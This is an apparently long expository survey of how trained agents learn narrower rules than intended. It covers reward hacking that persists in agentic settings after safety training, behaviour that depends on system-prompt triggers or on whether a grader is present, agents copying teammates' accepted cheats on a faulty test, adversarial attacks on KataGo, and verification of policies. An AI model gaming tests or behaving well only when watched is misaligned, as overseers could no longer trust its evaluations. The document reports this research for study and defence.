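Language models can also learn to behave well under a narrower condition than their developers intended. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a study of models trained by reinforcement learning in a production setting. The models could pass their coding tasks by reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how the work is graded. They learned to do this, and they also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding tests. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026),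 the researchers then gave the models safety training on chat-like prompts. Misbehaviour fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained in some agentic tests.

The Anthropic researchers called this context-dependent misalignment. It resembles the CoinRun result, because a model that behaves well only in chats would earn the same reward in that safety training as one that behaves well everywhere.

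Anthropic had more success when it changed the prompt in the original training to say that hacking was acceptable. Models still learned to hack, but their wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced this benefit with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They also tried to teach the same idea beforehand, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described hacking favourably when asked, but its answers were a poor predictor of how later training would affect it. After it learned to hack, it misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents.

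A prompt used in training can become the condition for bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using a system prompt containing that instruction. When they tested the model on other topics with the same prompt, 11.6 percent of its answers were misaligned, such as harmful advice.

In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on data that was 20 percent code with hidden security flaws and 80 percent ordinary chats. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of plain questions, but to 22.3 percent when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. The models in these experiments were trained on example answers, not rewards, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward training.

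A model's behavior can also depend on whether a grader is present. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a model trained on tasks that its developers knew were hackable. The model misbehaved in pursuit of reward but behaved well in tests that had no clear grader.

### Cheating that depends on teammates

An agent's behaviour can also depend on what rules other agents have broken without penalty. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade tailoring code to particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Some agents could also see a record of their teammates' submissions. The table shows results from several experiments with one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

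| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer had rejected all but one of the 172 cheats in the last row, so catching a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. But copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat.

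Vaid offers two explanations, and both probably play a part. The label may act as permission to cheat. When agents working alone were told only that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty record and no such message. The record also shows agents how to cheat, since it contains code that passes a test no program can pass without cheating. This would explain why many agents copied even rejected cheats.

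A warning from an honest agent worked much better if the system hadn't accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated when the record left the cheat unlabelled, compared with 82 percent when the record marked it as accepted.

Other models differed widely. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

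An agent could therefore pass every paired test of a rule while working alone, yet break the rule after seeing that another agent's violation was accepted. Paired tests for an airline's agent would need to vary the records of other agents' work as well as the booking.

Vaid changed what the agents saw but not their weights, so the experiments don't show whether reward training produced this dependence. Most of the effect stayed within a conversation. On a new problem, 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and cheating rates varied widely between them. In networks of 256 agents where no submission carried an "accepted" label, cheating reached 30 percent on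 one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated.

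## Failures on rare, long and adversarial inputs

A network can have a low violation rate in tests even if it has learned the wrong condition. The rate can also mislead simply because a test covers only a few of the many decisions an agent makes in use.

### Compliance over many decisions

If an agent follows a rule in 99 percent of its decisions, independently each time, its chance of making 100 decisions without a violation is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. To raise that chance to 99 percent, it would have to comply in 99.99 percent of decisions. Real mistakes are seldom independent. If they cluster in a few conversations, more conversations will have no violations, but those few may have several each.

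Researchers measure repeated success with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. (The similar-looking pass@k is the probability of at least one success.) If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass^k is p^k, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) sets out. For a task with c successes in n attempts, *WRIT* (2026), a paper on training agents that talk to users, gives the estimate

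    pass^k = (ways to choose k of the c successes) / (ways to choose k of the n attempts)

If four of five attempts at a task succeed, four of the ten possible sets of three attempts contain no failure, so pass^3 is 0.4. A benchmark's score is the average of this value over its tasks.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for 507 business tasks, which each model attempted 20 times. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 46.3 percent of attempts. Its pass^20, an estimate of the chance of succeeding on all 20 attempts at a task, was 11.8 percent, but it did so on only 44 tasks, or 8.7 percent. The estimate is higher because it raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes still counts for 0.36. If every task had offered the same 46.3 percent chance of success, pass^20 would have been about one in five million, so GPT-5.2 was evidently much more reliable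 on some tasks than on others.

Newer models are more consistent. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3 percent of attempts and had a pass^20 of 46.9 percent, slightly below Claude Opus 5's 47.5 percent, the highest of any model. Kimi-K3 completed 93.9 percent of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was only 17.6 percent, so judging it by its best attempts would greatly overstate its reliability. On 17 programming tasks in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 also had the highest pass^3, at 78.8 percent.

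These scores count failures of every kind, and many failed attempts may have broken no rule, so a model's pass^k for compliance alone could be much higher.

### How much a clean test proves

Shen's agent trained with a penalty committed no profitable violations in 48 restricted computing attempts. At 95 percent confidence, this result is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 6 percent. At that rate, the agent would still have about a 5 percent chance of 48 clean attempts in a row (0.94^48 ≈ 0.05), assuming the attempts are independent.

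If n trials produce no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no violations, or about 4,700 trials with one.

The trials also have to come from the situations the agent will meet in use. If 5 percent of an airline's cancellation requests concern part-flown bookings, 3,000 requests drawn at random will include about 150 of them. With no violations among those 150, the upper limit on the violation rate for part-flown bookings is 2 percent, which is 20 times the limit for requests overall. To get the same limit for part-flown bookings, a tester should sample 3,000 of those.

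Repeating the same tasks is an easy way to get many trials, but it gives much weaker evidence of reliability than testing different tasks. Suppose an agent always breaks the rule on 1 percent of bookings and never on the rest. If a tester picks 30 bookings at random and runs each one 100 times, there is a 74 percent chance that the agent will follow the rule in all 3,000 trials. With 3,000 different bookings, the chance is practically zero. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) therefore separates repeated runs, tasks and the broader scenarios they belong to. More runs of the same tasks reduce the uncertainty about those tasks, but not about others.

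Shen's 48 attempts covered only 24 tasks. If the two attempts at each task always had the same outcome, the test would contain 24 independent results, and the upper limit would be about 12 percent.

Repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same outcome. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that 19.3 percent of single runs passed, while all five runs passed in 13.8 percent of sets of five. If runs were independent and all tasks equally hard, all five would have passed in only 0.03 percent of sets. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on one type of task, meaning that they passed none of those tasks on all three attempts.

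### Longer lists and longer sums

An agent can also follow a rule on short inputs and fail to follow the same rule on long ones. In October 2026, Barman and colleagues reported asking Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, whether all the numbers in a list were positive. One version of the prompt also told it to assume the answer is yes, read from left to right, and switch to no at the first counterexample. This procedure requires remembering only whether a counterexample has appeared, however long the list is. It improved accuracy on short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists grew.

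They also trained small networks from scratch on lists of up to 40 numbers. Networks that learned to write down the current answer after every number handled longer lists than networks that learned only the answers, but even these networks failed when the lists were long enough.

Qwen3-32B, a newer model from 2025, had a similar problem with addition. The prompt contained a column-by-column procedure and an instruction to record the registers after each step. Qwen's share of correct sums fell from 90 percent with five-digit numbers to 39 percent with 35-digit numbers, while Llama's fell from 82 percent to zero. Compounding error explains most of Qwen's decline. If every digit carried the same independent risk of error, 90 percent at five digits would become 48 percent at 35. The same calculation for Llama gives 25 percent rather than zero, so its risk per digit must have risen with length.

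Qwen's records suggest that it mostly wasn't using the procedure. It removed the used digits correctly in more than 99.9 percent of steps, but it got the carry right in only 49 percent, about what it would have scored by always writing the same value. With five-digit numbers, only 24 of its 90 correct sums had a correct record. When it added 55900 and 40560, the recorded steps led to 100000, but the model then gave the right answer, 96460. A supervisor who checked only the sums would have concluded that it was following the procedure.

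Both models are old and worked without tools, and Qwen had its extended reasoning switched off. A current agent could write a line of code to check a list of any length, so these accuracy figures shouldn't be applied to it. But the general problem remains. In Goldstein and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 met far fewer constraints when they applied to a whole document than when each applied to one section.

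### Training an opponent for KataGo

An adversary searches for inputs that cause failure, whereas long lists and odd bookings turn up by accident. Researchers have studied such attacks unusually thoroughly in the board game Go.

The rules of Go are exact. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by occupying its last liberty. KataGo, an open-source program first developed by David Wu, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves, and it is far stronger than the best human players under normal conditions.

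In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents to beat the Go AI KataGo. Each opponent played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones whenever it won often enough. It learned only from its own moves. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights.

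The first opponent won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. The researchers added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The opponent lost all 1,000 games against this version.

So they trained another opponent against the version with the rule. This opponent lured KataGo into building a large group that looped back on itself, then surrounded the loop and captured it. The opponent won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is roughly one position examined in the search. KataGo plays well above the best human level at that setting. At ten million visits per move, the opponent still won 72 percent of 50 games. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits,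 it did not find a correct move even with a billion visits.

The opponent was so weak at Go that a novice could beat it. Training it took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. In the games KataGo lost, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until late in the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would normally make winning hopeless. The computer opponent won a few games against two other programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without training against them.

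### Miscounting liberties on a loop

Wu proposed an explanation in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online post about the attack. KataGo's network was convolutional, so most of its layers pass information only between neighbouring points of the board. A natural way for such a network to count liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's own liberties along the way.

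On a group shaped like a line or a tree, this gives the right total. On a loop, the count can go all the way round and start again. If a loop has three liberties and the count goes round twice, the network counts six, so a group close to capture looks safe. A correct method has to keep track of which points it has already counted, which is easy to program but harder for a network to learn. Wu estimated that large loops of the relevant kind occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of ordinary games, so the two ways of counting would have earned the same reward for nearly all of KataGo's training.

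The best evidence for this account is that KataGo generally judged the same positions correctly once Wu broke the loop, even if the inner group stayed surrounded. Wang and colleagues also compared a loop with a nearly identical position without one, and found that the network's activity diverged in a few channels of one layer. Neither result shows how the network counts, and Wu was just over 70 percent confident in the general explanation.

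### Three defences

KataGo's developers began adding loop positions to its training in December 2022, as starting points for 0.08 percent of its games against itself. By May 2023, the opponent that had beaten the original KataGo won none of 50 games against the new version. By the rule of 3/n, that result puts this opponent's true win rate below about 6 percent, but it doesn't show how well the opponent would do with more training. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further, and it won 47 percent of 400 games, even though KataGo was now using much more search.

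Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first extended KataGo's own approach with more loop positions and longer training. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an opponent and training KataGo to beat it. The third replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, the design behind language models, in which distant points on the board can exchange information directly. The researchers then trained new opponents against each defended program.

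| Defence | New opponent's method | Defender's visits per move | New opponent's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loop positions in training, December 2023 version | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same version | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| Loop positions in training, May 2024 version | Loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same program, another opponent | Loop | 512 | 81% |
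| Transformer network | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and some attacks rarely worked when the defender searched more. The opponent that won 81 percent of games when the defender used 512 visits won only 4 percent at 4,096. In the nine rounds of training, each new version of KataGo learned to win more than 95 percent of games against the opponent it had trained against. But small changes to the shape of the loop or the stones inside it, which make little difference to a human player, were enough to defeat it again.

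The "gift" attack exploits another rule that seldom matters. Go forbids moves that would repeat an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo gave away two stones in a situation where it needed to capture one back, but this rule made the recapture illegal. The network failed to account for the rule even though its input marks the moves that the rule forbids.

The transformer's failure suggests that local message-passing is not the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is a cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore the strange positions an attacker would aim for.

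Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (about March 2026) is an edited interview from the All Things Go podcast. In it, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, after training on many more examples. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved. Loops can combine with so many other features of a position that training will always miss some combinations, whereas people usually grasp the idea after a few examples. Wu also said that nobody is entirely sure why networks make this mistake, a more cautious account than he gave in 2023.

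The KataGo project has since released a transformer network of its own. AI Sensei, a service that uses KataGo to review games, reports in *Transformers are here* that the analysis is stronger and misreads complicated fights less often. These are improvements in ordinary play, so they don't show how the network would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

### From Go to other systems

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because a network should be easy to defend there. On average, the program plays far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and playing well against attackers doesn't conflict with playing well in general. Adam Gleave, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that if researchers can't fix the problem in Go, they are unlikely to fix similar ones in chatbots in the near term.

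I think that goes a little too far. KataGo had learned almost entirely from games against itself, while language models learn from a wide variety of human text, and their developers train them against many kinds of attack. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The opponents they trained also needed a frozen copy of KataGo to practise against, whereas a company can monitor its customers, block those who keep probing its agent, and change the agent when it finds a weakness.

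But the general pattern does appear elsewhere. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes a long cycle in which researchers defend neural networks against known attacks and others then find new attacks. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) found that agents trained by self-play in small games, including simplified poker, were brittle when an adversary could remove some of their legal moves, which KataGo's opponents could not do. When OpenAI trained an attacker against a frozen model that had learned to rank instructions, the attacker succeeded more often with practice. Keeping a program secret may not help much either, since a person who had read about the loop trick could use it on programs they had never practised against.

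KataGo also didn't break the rules of Go in any of these games, because ordinary code prevents illegal moves. Its network misjudged whether a group was in danger, a condition it had to work out from the whole board. An airline agent can check a database field to see whether a passenger has flown, so the KataGo win rates don't indicate how often it would get this condition wrong. The comparison is closer for conditions the agent has to judge, such as whether a customer has really agreed to a cancellation.

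## Learned policies compared with explicit programs

KataGo's network misevaluated groups whose liberties a few lines of code could have counted. One response is to make the whole policy a program in a small programming language, which is called a programmatic policy. A computer usually finds the program by search, running candidates and comparing the rewards they earn. People design the language, but nobody writes the rule by hand, as a programmer would for the airline.

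### A driving program

Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, searched for programs that drive a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. This one controls the accelerator:

    if -0.011 < track_position < 0.011:
        target = 0.45
    else:
        target = 0.39
    acceleration = 3.54 * (target - rpm)
                 + 0.03 * (sum of recent values of target - rpm)
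                 + 53.39 * (previous_rpm - rpm)

The track position is 0 on the centre line, and `rpm` is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The program's conditional rule is to aim for the higher engine speed only if the car is very close to the centre line. The last three lines are a PID controller, a standard engineering method that responds to the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. The program reads two of the car's 29 sensors.

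### Searching for programs

Policy-gradient methods rely on how behaviour changes when a number changes slightly. A program's constants can change slightly, but its structure can't, and adding an "if" or reading a different sensor may alter the behaviour completely. Researchers have therefore found other ways to search for programs.

One is to imitate a network. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, did this in four steps.

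1. Reinforcement learning trains an ordinary neural network to drive.
2. A person writes a sketch, which is a grammar that limits programs to a certain shape. For TORCS, the sketch allowed "if" statements that choose between PID controllers.
3. The search lists short programs of that shape and tunes their constants until their actions are close to the network's in a set of recorded situations.
4. The best program drives a lap. It gets into situations that the network never reached, so the search works out what the network would have done in them, adds these to the record and returns to step 3.

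The search stops when the program's reward no longer improves. When either the sketch or the extra situations in step 4 were left out, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could complete the race. Without a network to imitate, the search found a program for the easier of two tracks, but its laps took twice as long.

A program found by imitating a trained network can inherit the network's failures. When Verma, Le and colleagues repeated this method 25 times on each of five tracks, the programs crashed exactly as often as the networks they imitated, in 24 to 92 percent of runs. Their own method, PROPEL, starts from a simple hand-written controller. It adds a small network to the current program, improves the combination with a policy gradient, finds a new program that imitates the combination, and repeats. PROPEL's programs crashed in 4 to 16 percent of runs.

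*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2025) describes two other approaches. LEAPS, a method from 2021, searches a learned space of programs. To build this space, it generates random programs and trains a network to turn each one into a list of numbers and back again. The training also places programs that behave similarly close together. To solve a task, LEAPS picks many points in the space, decodes them into programs and runs them, then concentrates on the area around the best ones. The search can improve gradually because a small step in the space usually changes behaviour only slightly.

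The other approach fits a state machine in which each state prescribes an action. A machine for leaving a tight parking space might drive forward and to the left until the car in front is too close, then reverse to the right, repeating this until it has room to leave. Two learners take turns. The first searches for action sequences that earn high reward and stay close to what the current machine can do. The second groups those actions into states and searches for simple tests, such as whether a distance is below 0.30, that determine when to switch states.

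### The claim that programs generalise better

In 2018, Verma, Murali and colleagues compared neural networks with explicit programs for driving, using two tracks for training and four others for testing. The networks were faster on the training tracks but crashed on all four new ones, which the programs finished. The programs were also more robust to faulty sensors. When the two sensors that the program relied on failed half the time, it drove 1,976 metres on the easier track before crashing, while the network drove 21.

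The 2019 results were more mixed. With five tracks, there are 20 ways to train on one and test on another. In 10 of these pairings, most of the PROPEL programs completed a lap on the test track, and in 2, most of the networks did. But in 8 of the 20, most of the networks had never learned to complete the training track, so their crashes on the test track are weak evidence about generalisation. In the other 12, most of the programs completed a lap in 5 pairings and most of the networks in 2. The programs did better, but they also usually crashed on a new track.

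Rajabpour and colleagues then asked whether programs had done better because they were programs or because the two kinds of agent differed in other ways. They re-examined published comparisons in car racing, grid worlds and parking, and proposed a harder maze.

### Car racing with a more cautious reward

The researchers suspected that the racing programs transferred because they drove more slowly. To test this, they changed the reward that trained the networks. At each step it was

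    β × v cos θ − |v sin θ| − v|d|

where v is the car's speed, θ is the angle between the car and the track, and d is the distance from the centre line. Every term contains v, so driving faster pays only while β cos θ is greater than |sin θ| + |d|. With the original β of 1, a car on the centre line gains from speed until it points 45 degrees away from the track's direction. With a β of 0.5, it gains only up to about 27 degrees.

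| Track | Program | Network, β = 1 | Network, β = 0.5 | Share of β = 0.5 networks that finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 | – |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 76% |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 69% |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 | – |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | 100% |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | 100% |

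The table gives average lap times for each training track, followed by those for the two new tracks used to test transfer from it. Changing one number in the reward let most of the trained networks finish tracks where the earlier networks had crashed.

The percentages include only networks that had learned their training track, which were 13 of the 30 trained on G-Track-1 and 4 of the 15 trained on Aalborg. Only a third of all 30 networks trained on G-Track-1 could drive G-Track-2.

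Slow driving also can't fully explain why programs transferred. On G-Track-1 the program was much faster than the cautious networks, yet it finished both new tracks in all three runs. Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that programs would stop transferring if the search found faster ones, but did not test this.

### Grid worlds with fewer things to see

The next comparison used Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Agents trained on 8×8 or 12×12 grids and then attempted the same tasks on 100×100 grids. In the original study, the programs from LEAPS transferred perfectly on two tasks, while a network that saw the whole grid failed on all five.

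Rajabpour and colleagues limited a small network's observations to the four yes-or-no readings available to the programs: whether the squares ahead, to the left and to the right were clear, and whether there was a marker on its own square. They also gave it the last action it had taken. Without this, a robot climbing a staircase and one descending it can receive identical inputs.

| Average return on 100×100 grids (maximum 1) | LEAPS programs | Network that sees the whole grid | Network with nearby readings and last action |
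| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The new network transferred perfectly on four of the five tasks, and on two of those it did much better than the programs. On Harvester it scored only 0.59 even on small grids, so it had not fully learned that task.

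The comparison somewhat favors the new network, because its designers tried many combinations of training settings before choosing one, while the results in the other columns are carried over from 2021. Still, tuning is unlikely to explain a perfect average over 30 training runs.

### Parking in a tighter space

In the parking task, the agent has to drive out of a gap between two parked cars. The gap was 12.0 to 13.5 units in training and 11.0 to 12.0 in the test. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 networks and tried each from 100 starting positions.

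| | State machines | Networks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success in training | 26% | 86% |
| Average success in test | 16% | 18% |
| Solved all 100 training positions | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Solved all 100 test positions | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

State machines and networks have about the same average success in the test. The last two rows are more useful for choosing an agent. A developer who kept only agents with a perfect training record would have kept two state machines, which both passed every test, and six networks, which all failed somewhere in the test. This is weak evidence for state machines in general, because two machines are a small sample and 28 of the 30 searches produced a machine with an imperfect training record.

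### A maze that needs memory

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that these benchmarks are too easy to show what programs can do. In an ordinary Karel maze, an agent can reach the exit by keeping a wall on its right, which requires almost no memory. So they built a maze with wide corridors and few walls, where this strategy fails and an agent has to remember where it has been.

Despite its learned memory, a recurrent network trained on 20×20 mazes with 30 random seeds had an average return of 0.09 at that size and 0.11 on 100×100 mazes. The same study tested FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes Python programs and revises the ones that score best. After 21 rounds, FunSearch produced breadth-first search, a textbook method that explores all squares one step away, then all squares two steps away, and so on until it reaches the goal. This program solved all ten test mazes at both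 sizes.

The researchers acknowledge that breadth-first search assumes the agent can jump between distant squares, because the next square to explore may be on the other side of the maze. The published program avoids this problem by exploring a map in the computer's memory and then sending the robot along the finished path. It reads the position of every wall and of the goal, and the instructions to the language model included the code for reading them. The network, by contrast, sensed only the squares around it.

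The comparison is therefore between a program with a map and a network without one. It also rests on a single run of FunSearch, whose language model was very likely trained on many examples of breadth-first search.

Some networks are likely to struggle even with a map, for separate reasons. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) used policy gradients to train graph networks, which pass information between connected objects, on small planning problems. A graph network with L layers cannot compute shortest paths longer than L because information moves only one connection per layer, whereas breadth-first search repeats the same step for as long as the path requires.

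### Choosing what the network sees

The grid-world result shows that a neural network can transfer perfectly to much larger problems, but much of this success came from the choice of input. Four yes-or-no readings have 16 possible combinations, and Karel has five actions, so the network could receive only about 80 different inputs, and a table with that many rows could represent the same policy. A 100×100 grid would be far outside the training range if the network received the whole grid, but it contains almost nothing new when the input covers only the immediate surroundings. GenZ-LTL benefited in the same way because it received only the current subgoal of a long formula.

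The choice of memory also mattered. In the original study, a recurrent network that received only the nearby readings and had to learn what to remember scored 0.13 on small staircases, whereas the network that was given its last action scored 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues likewise gave their agents memory directly, by adding the reward machine's state to the observation.

Designers must already know much of the rule to choose these inputs. For example, an airline could train a network whose only input is whether any flight in the booking has been flown. This network couldn't learn the mistaken rule about departure dates, and customers couldn't get a cancellation by arguing with it. But its designers would have to know which fact matters and how to compute it, and once they know that, the three-line program is easier to write and check.

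Programs also benefit from their designers' knowledge. The language for Karel includes a function that tests whether the square ahead is clear, and the racing sketch includes PID controllers, which engineers had developed long before. I think much of the apparent advantage of programs came from this built-in knowledge, and networks given comparable knowledge often did as well. The racing networks needed a different kind of knowledge. They kept all 29 sensors, but someone had to foresee that the original reward would encourage too much speed.

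Explicit programs still have an advantage over learned policies when a rule needs a loop or a growing list, because a few lines of code can handle inputs of any length. They are also much easier to verify.

### Proving something about a program

Verifying a policy means proving that it has some property for every input in a stated set. Verma, Le and colleagues proved that the acceleration program above is smooth. If the engine speed changes by less than 0.003 in total over the last six readings, the acceleration changes by less than 0.63 from one step to the next.

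They used Z3, a tool that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true together. The conditions were the program, nearly steady engine readings, and a jump in acceleration of 0.63 or more. If no inputs satisfy all three, the program never makes a jump that large when the readings are nearly steady. The proof took 0.49 seconds.

The program is short enough to check this roughly by hand. The biggest change comes from crossing the edge of the central strip, which moves the target by 0.06 and the first term by 3.54 × 0.06, or about 0.21. The last term can change by at most 53.39 × 0.003, or about 0.16. The rest adds about 0.02 if the sum covers five readings, as it did in the 2018 programs. The total is about 0.39, well under 0.63.

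How useful a proof is depends on the property it establishes. Verma, Murali and colleagues also proved that their acceleration program always gives a value between −54.53 and 53.03, but they describe this result as not very useful because the simulator cuts off extreme values anyway. A car that accelerates smoothly can still hit a wall. Proving that it stays on the track would require a mathematical model of the car and the track as well as the program.

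### Proving something about a network

In 2018, Verma, Murali and colleagues could not verify their driving network in a reasonable time because of its size. It had three layers of 600 units each, plus some smaller ones, and researchers had tested Reluplex, a leading verifier of the time, only on networks up to 300 units wide.

Neural networks are hard to verify exactly because their units can be on or off. A typical unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. An exact verifier may have to consider many combinations of on and off units, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the network.

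Faster methods calculate bounds instead. They start with a range for each input and work out a range for each unit, layer by layer, up to the output. If the output range contains no forbidden output, the policy is safe for all those inputs. But the calculated range can be wider than the true one. Suppose two units both copy an input x that lies between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The answer is always 0, but a method that bounds each unit separately gets a range from −1 to 1. Splitting the inputs into x below 0.5 and x above 0.5 narrows the range to between −0.5 and 0.5, and further splits narrow it more. With many inputs, the amount of computation grows quickly. Halving the range of each of the car's 29 sensors just once would give more than 500 million regions to check.

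Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, find that tools for checking one decision at a time are now the most mature. In their example, an obstacle is directly ahead of a robot, and the verifier has to show that the robot won't choose "forward" for any sensor readings within the expected noise. The standard tests still use small networks for tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft.

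Some tools try to find every input for which a policy acts unsafely. On one collision-avoidance problem, an exact method took 6,352 seconds. A method that relies partly on random sampling took 0.3 seconds, but it found only 90.5 percent of the unsafe region, and a small part of what it marked as unsafe was actually safe. On the spacecraft task, the fast methods found about three quarters of the unsafe region.

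A policy can also pass every check on individual decisions and still fail over time. Each action affects what the agent meets next, so small errors can build up until the agent reaches a situation that no check covered. Verifying whole attempts requires a model of the environment, and the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the length of the attempt. If the rule is a formula in linear temporal logic, the verifier also has to track every combination of the environment's state and the state of the automaton that represents the formula. Policies with a learned memory are even harder to verify, because the verifier has to determine which memory states real histories could produce.

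Marzari and colleagues list verifying transformers as an open problem. A transformer's attention mechanism doesn't fit the on-or-off description that most verifiers rely on, and its input can be a history of any length. The transformers in language-model agents are also far larger than the networks in these tests. An airline therefore has no practical way to prove from its agent's weights that the agent will never try to cancel a part-flown booking, although the airline could put a check between the agent and the database.

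### Household tasks with an explicit action model

Explicit control can be combined with a neural network. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model, which accepts images and text, explores a simulated home, and a symbolic planner then ensures that every step of the plan is possible.

In the first phase, the model chooses where to look and which containers to open. Ordinary code records facts about the scene, such as which objects are in the fridge, and accepts an object's location only if several views or a successful action support it. In the second phase, a language model writes a plan that must follow an action model, which lists what must be true before each action and what changes afterwards. Putting an apple in the fridge might require the robot to be holding the apple and the fridge to be open. If the fridge is closed, the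 program gives zero probability to any token that would spell out that action. A tree search then compares possible plans and looks for one that reaches the goal.

The researchers tested this on two sets of household tasks, VirtualHome and ALFWorld, and compared it with models that chose the next action directly from each image.

| Agent | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit action model, 4 billion parameters | 94.5% | 90.3% |
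| Explicit action model, 27 billion parameters | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Direct policy, 4 billion parameters | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Direct policy, 27 billion parameters | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Direct policy, Gemini-3-Flash | 91.0% | 50.8% |

The smallest agent with an action model beat a direct policy almost seven times its size by 32 percentage points on VirtualHome and 63 on ALFWorld. Gemini-3-Flash came close to the smallest agent's score on VirtualHome, so a strong enough model may do well on the simpler tasks without much help.

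Another experiment separated the contributions of the action model and the search. It compared four versions that all used the same 27-billion-parameter model and started from the same recorded facts.

| Planning method | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| Action model only | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| Search only | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| Both | 99.0% | 95.5% |

The first version did no better than the direct policy, so recording the facts explicitly was evidently not enough. On ALFWorld, where plans could be much longer, neither the action model nor the search achieved much alone. The action model ensures that each step is possible, but a sequence of possible steps may never reach the goal.

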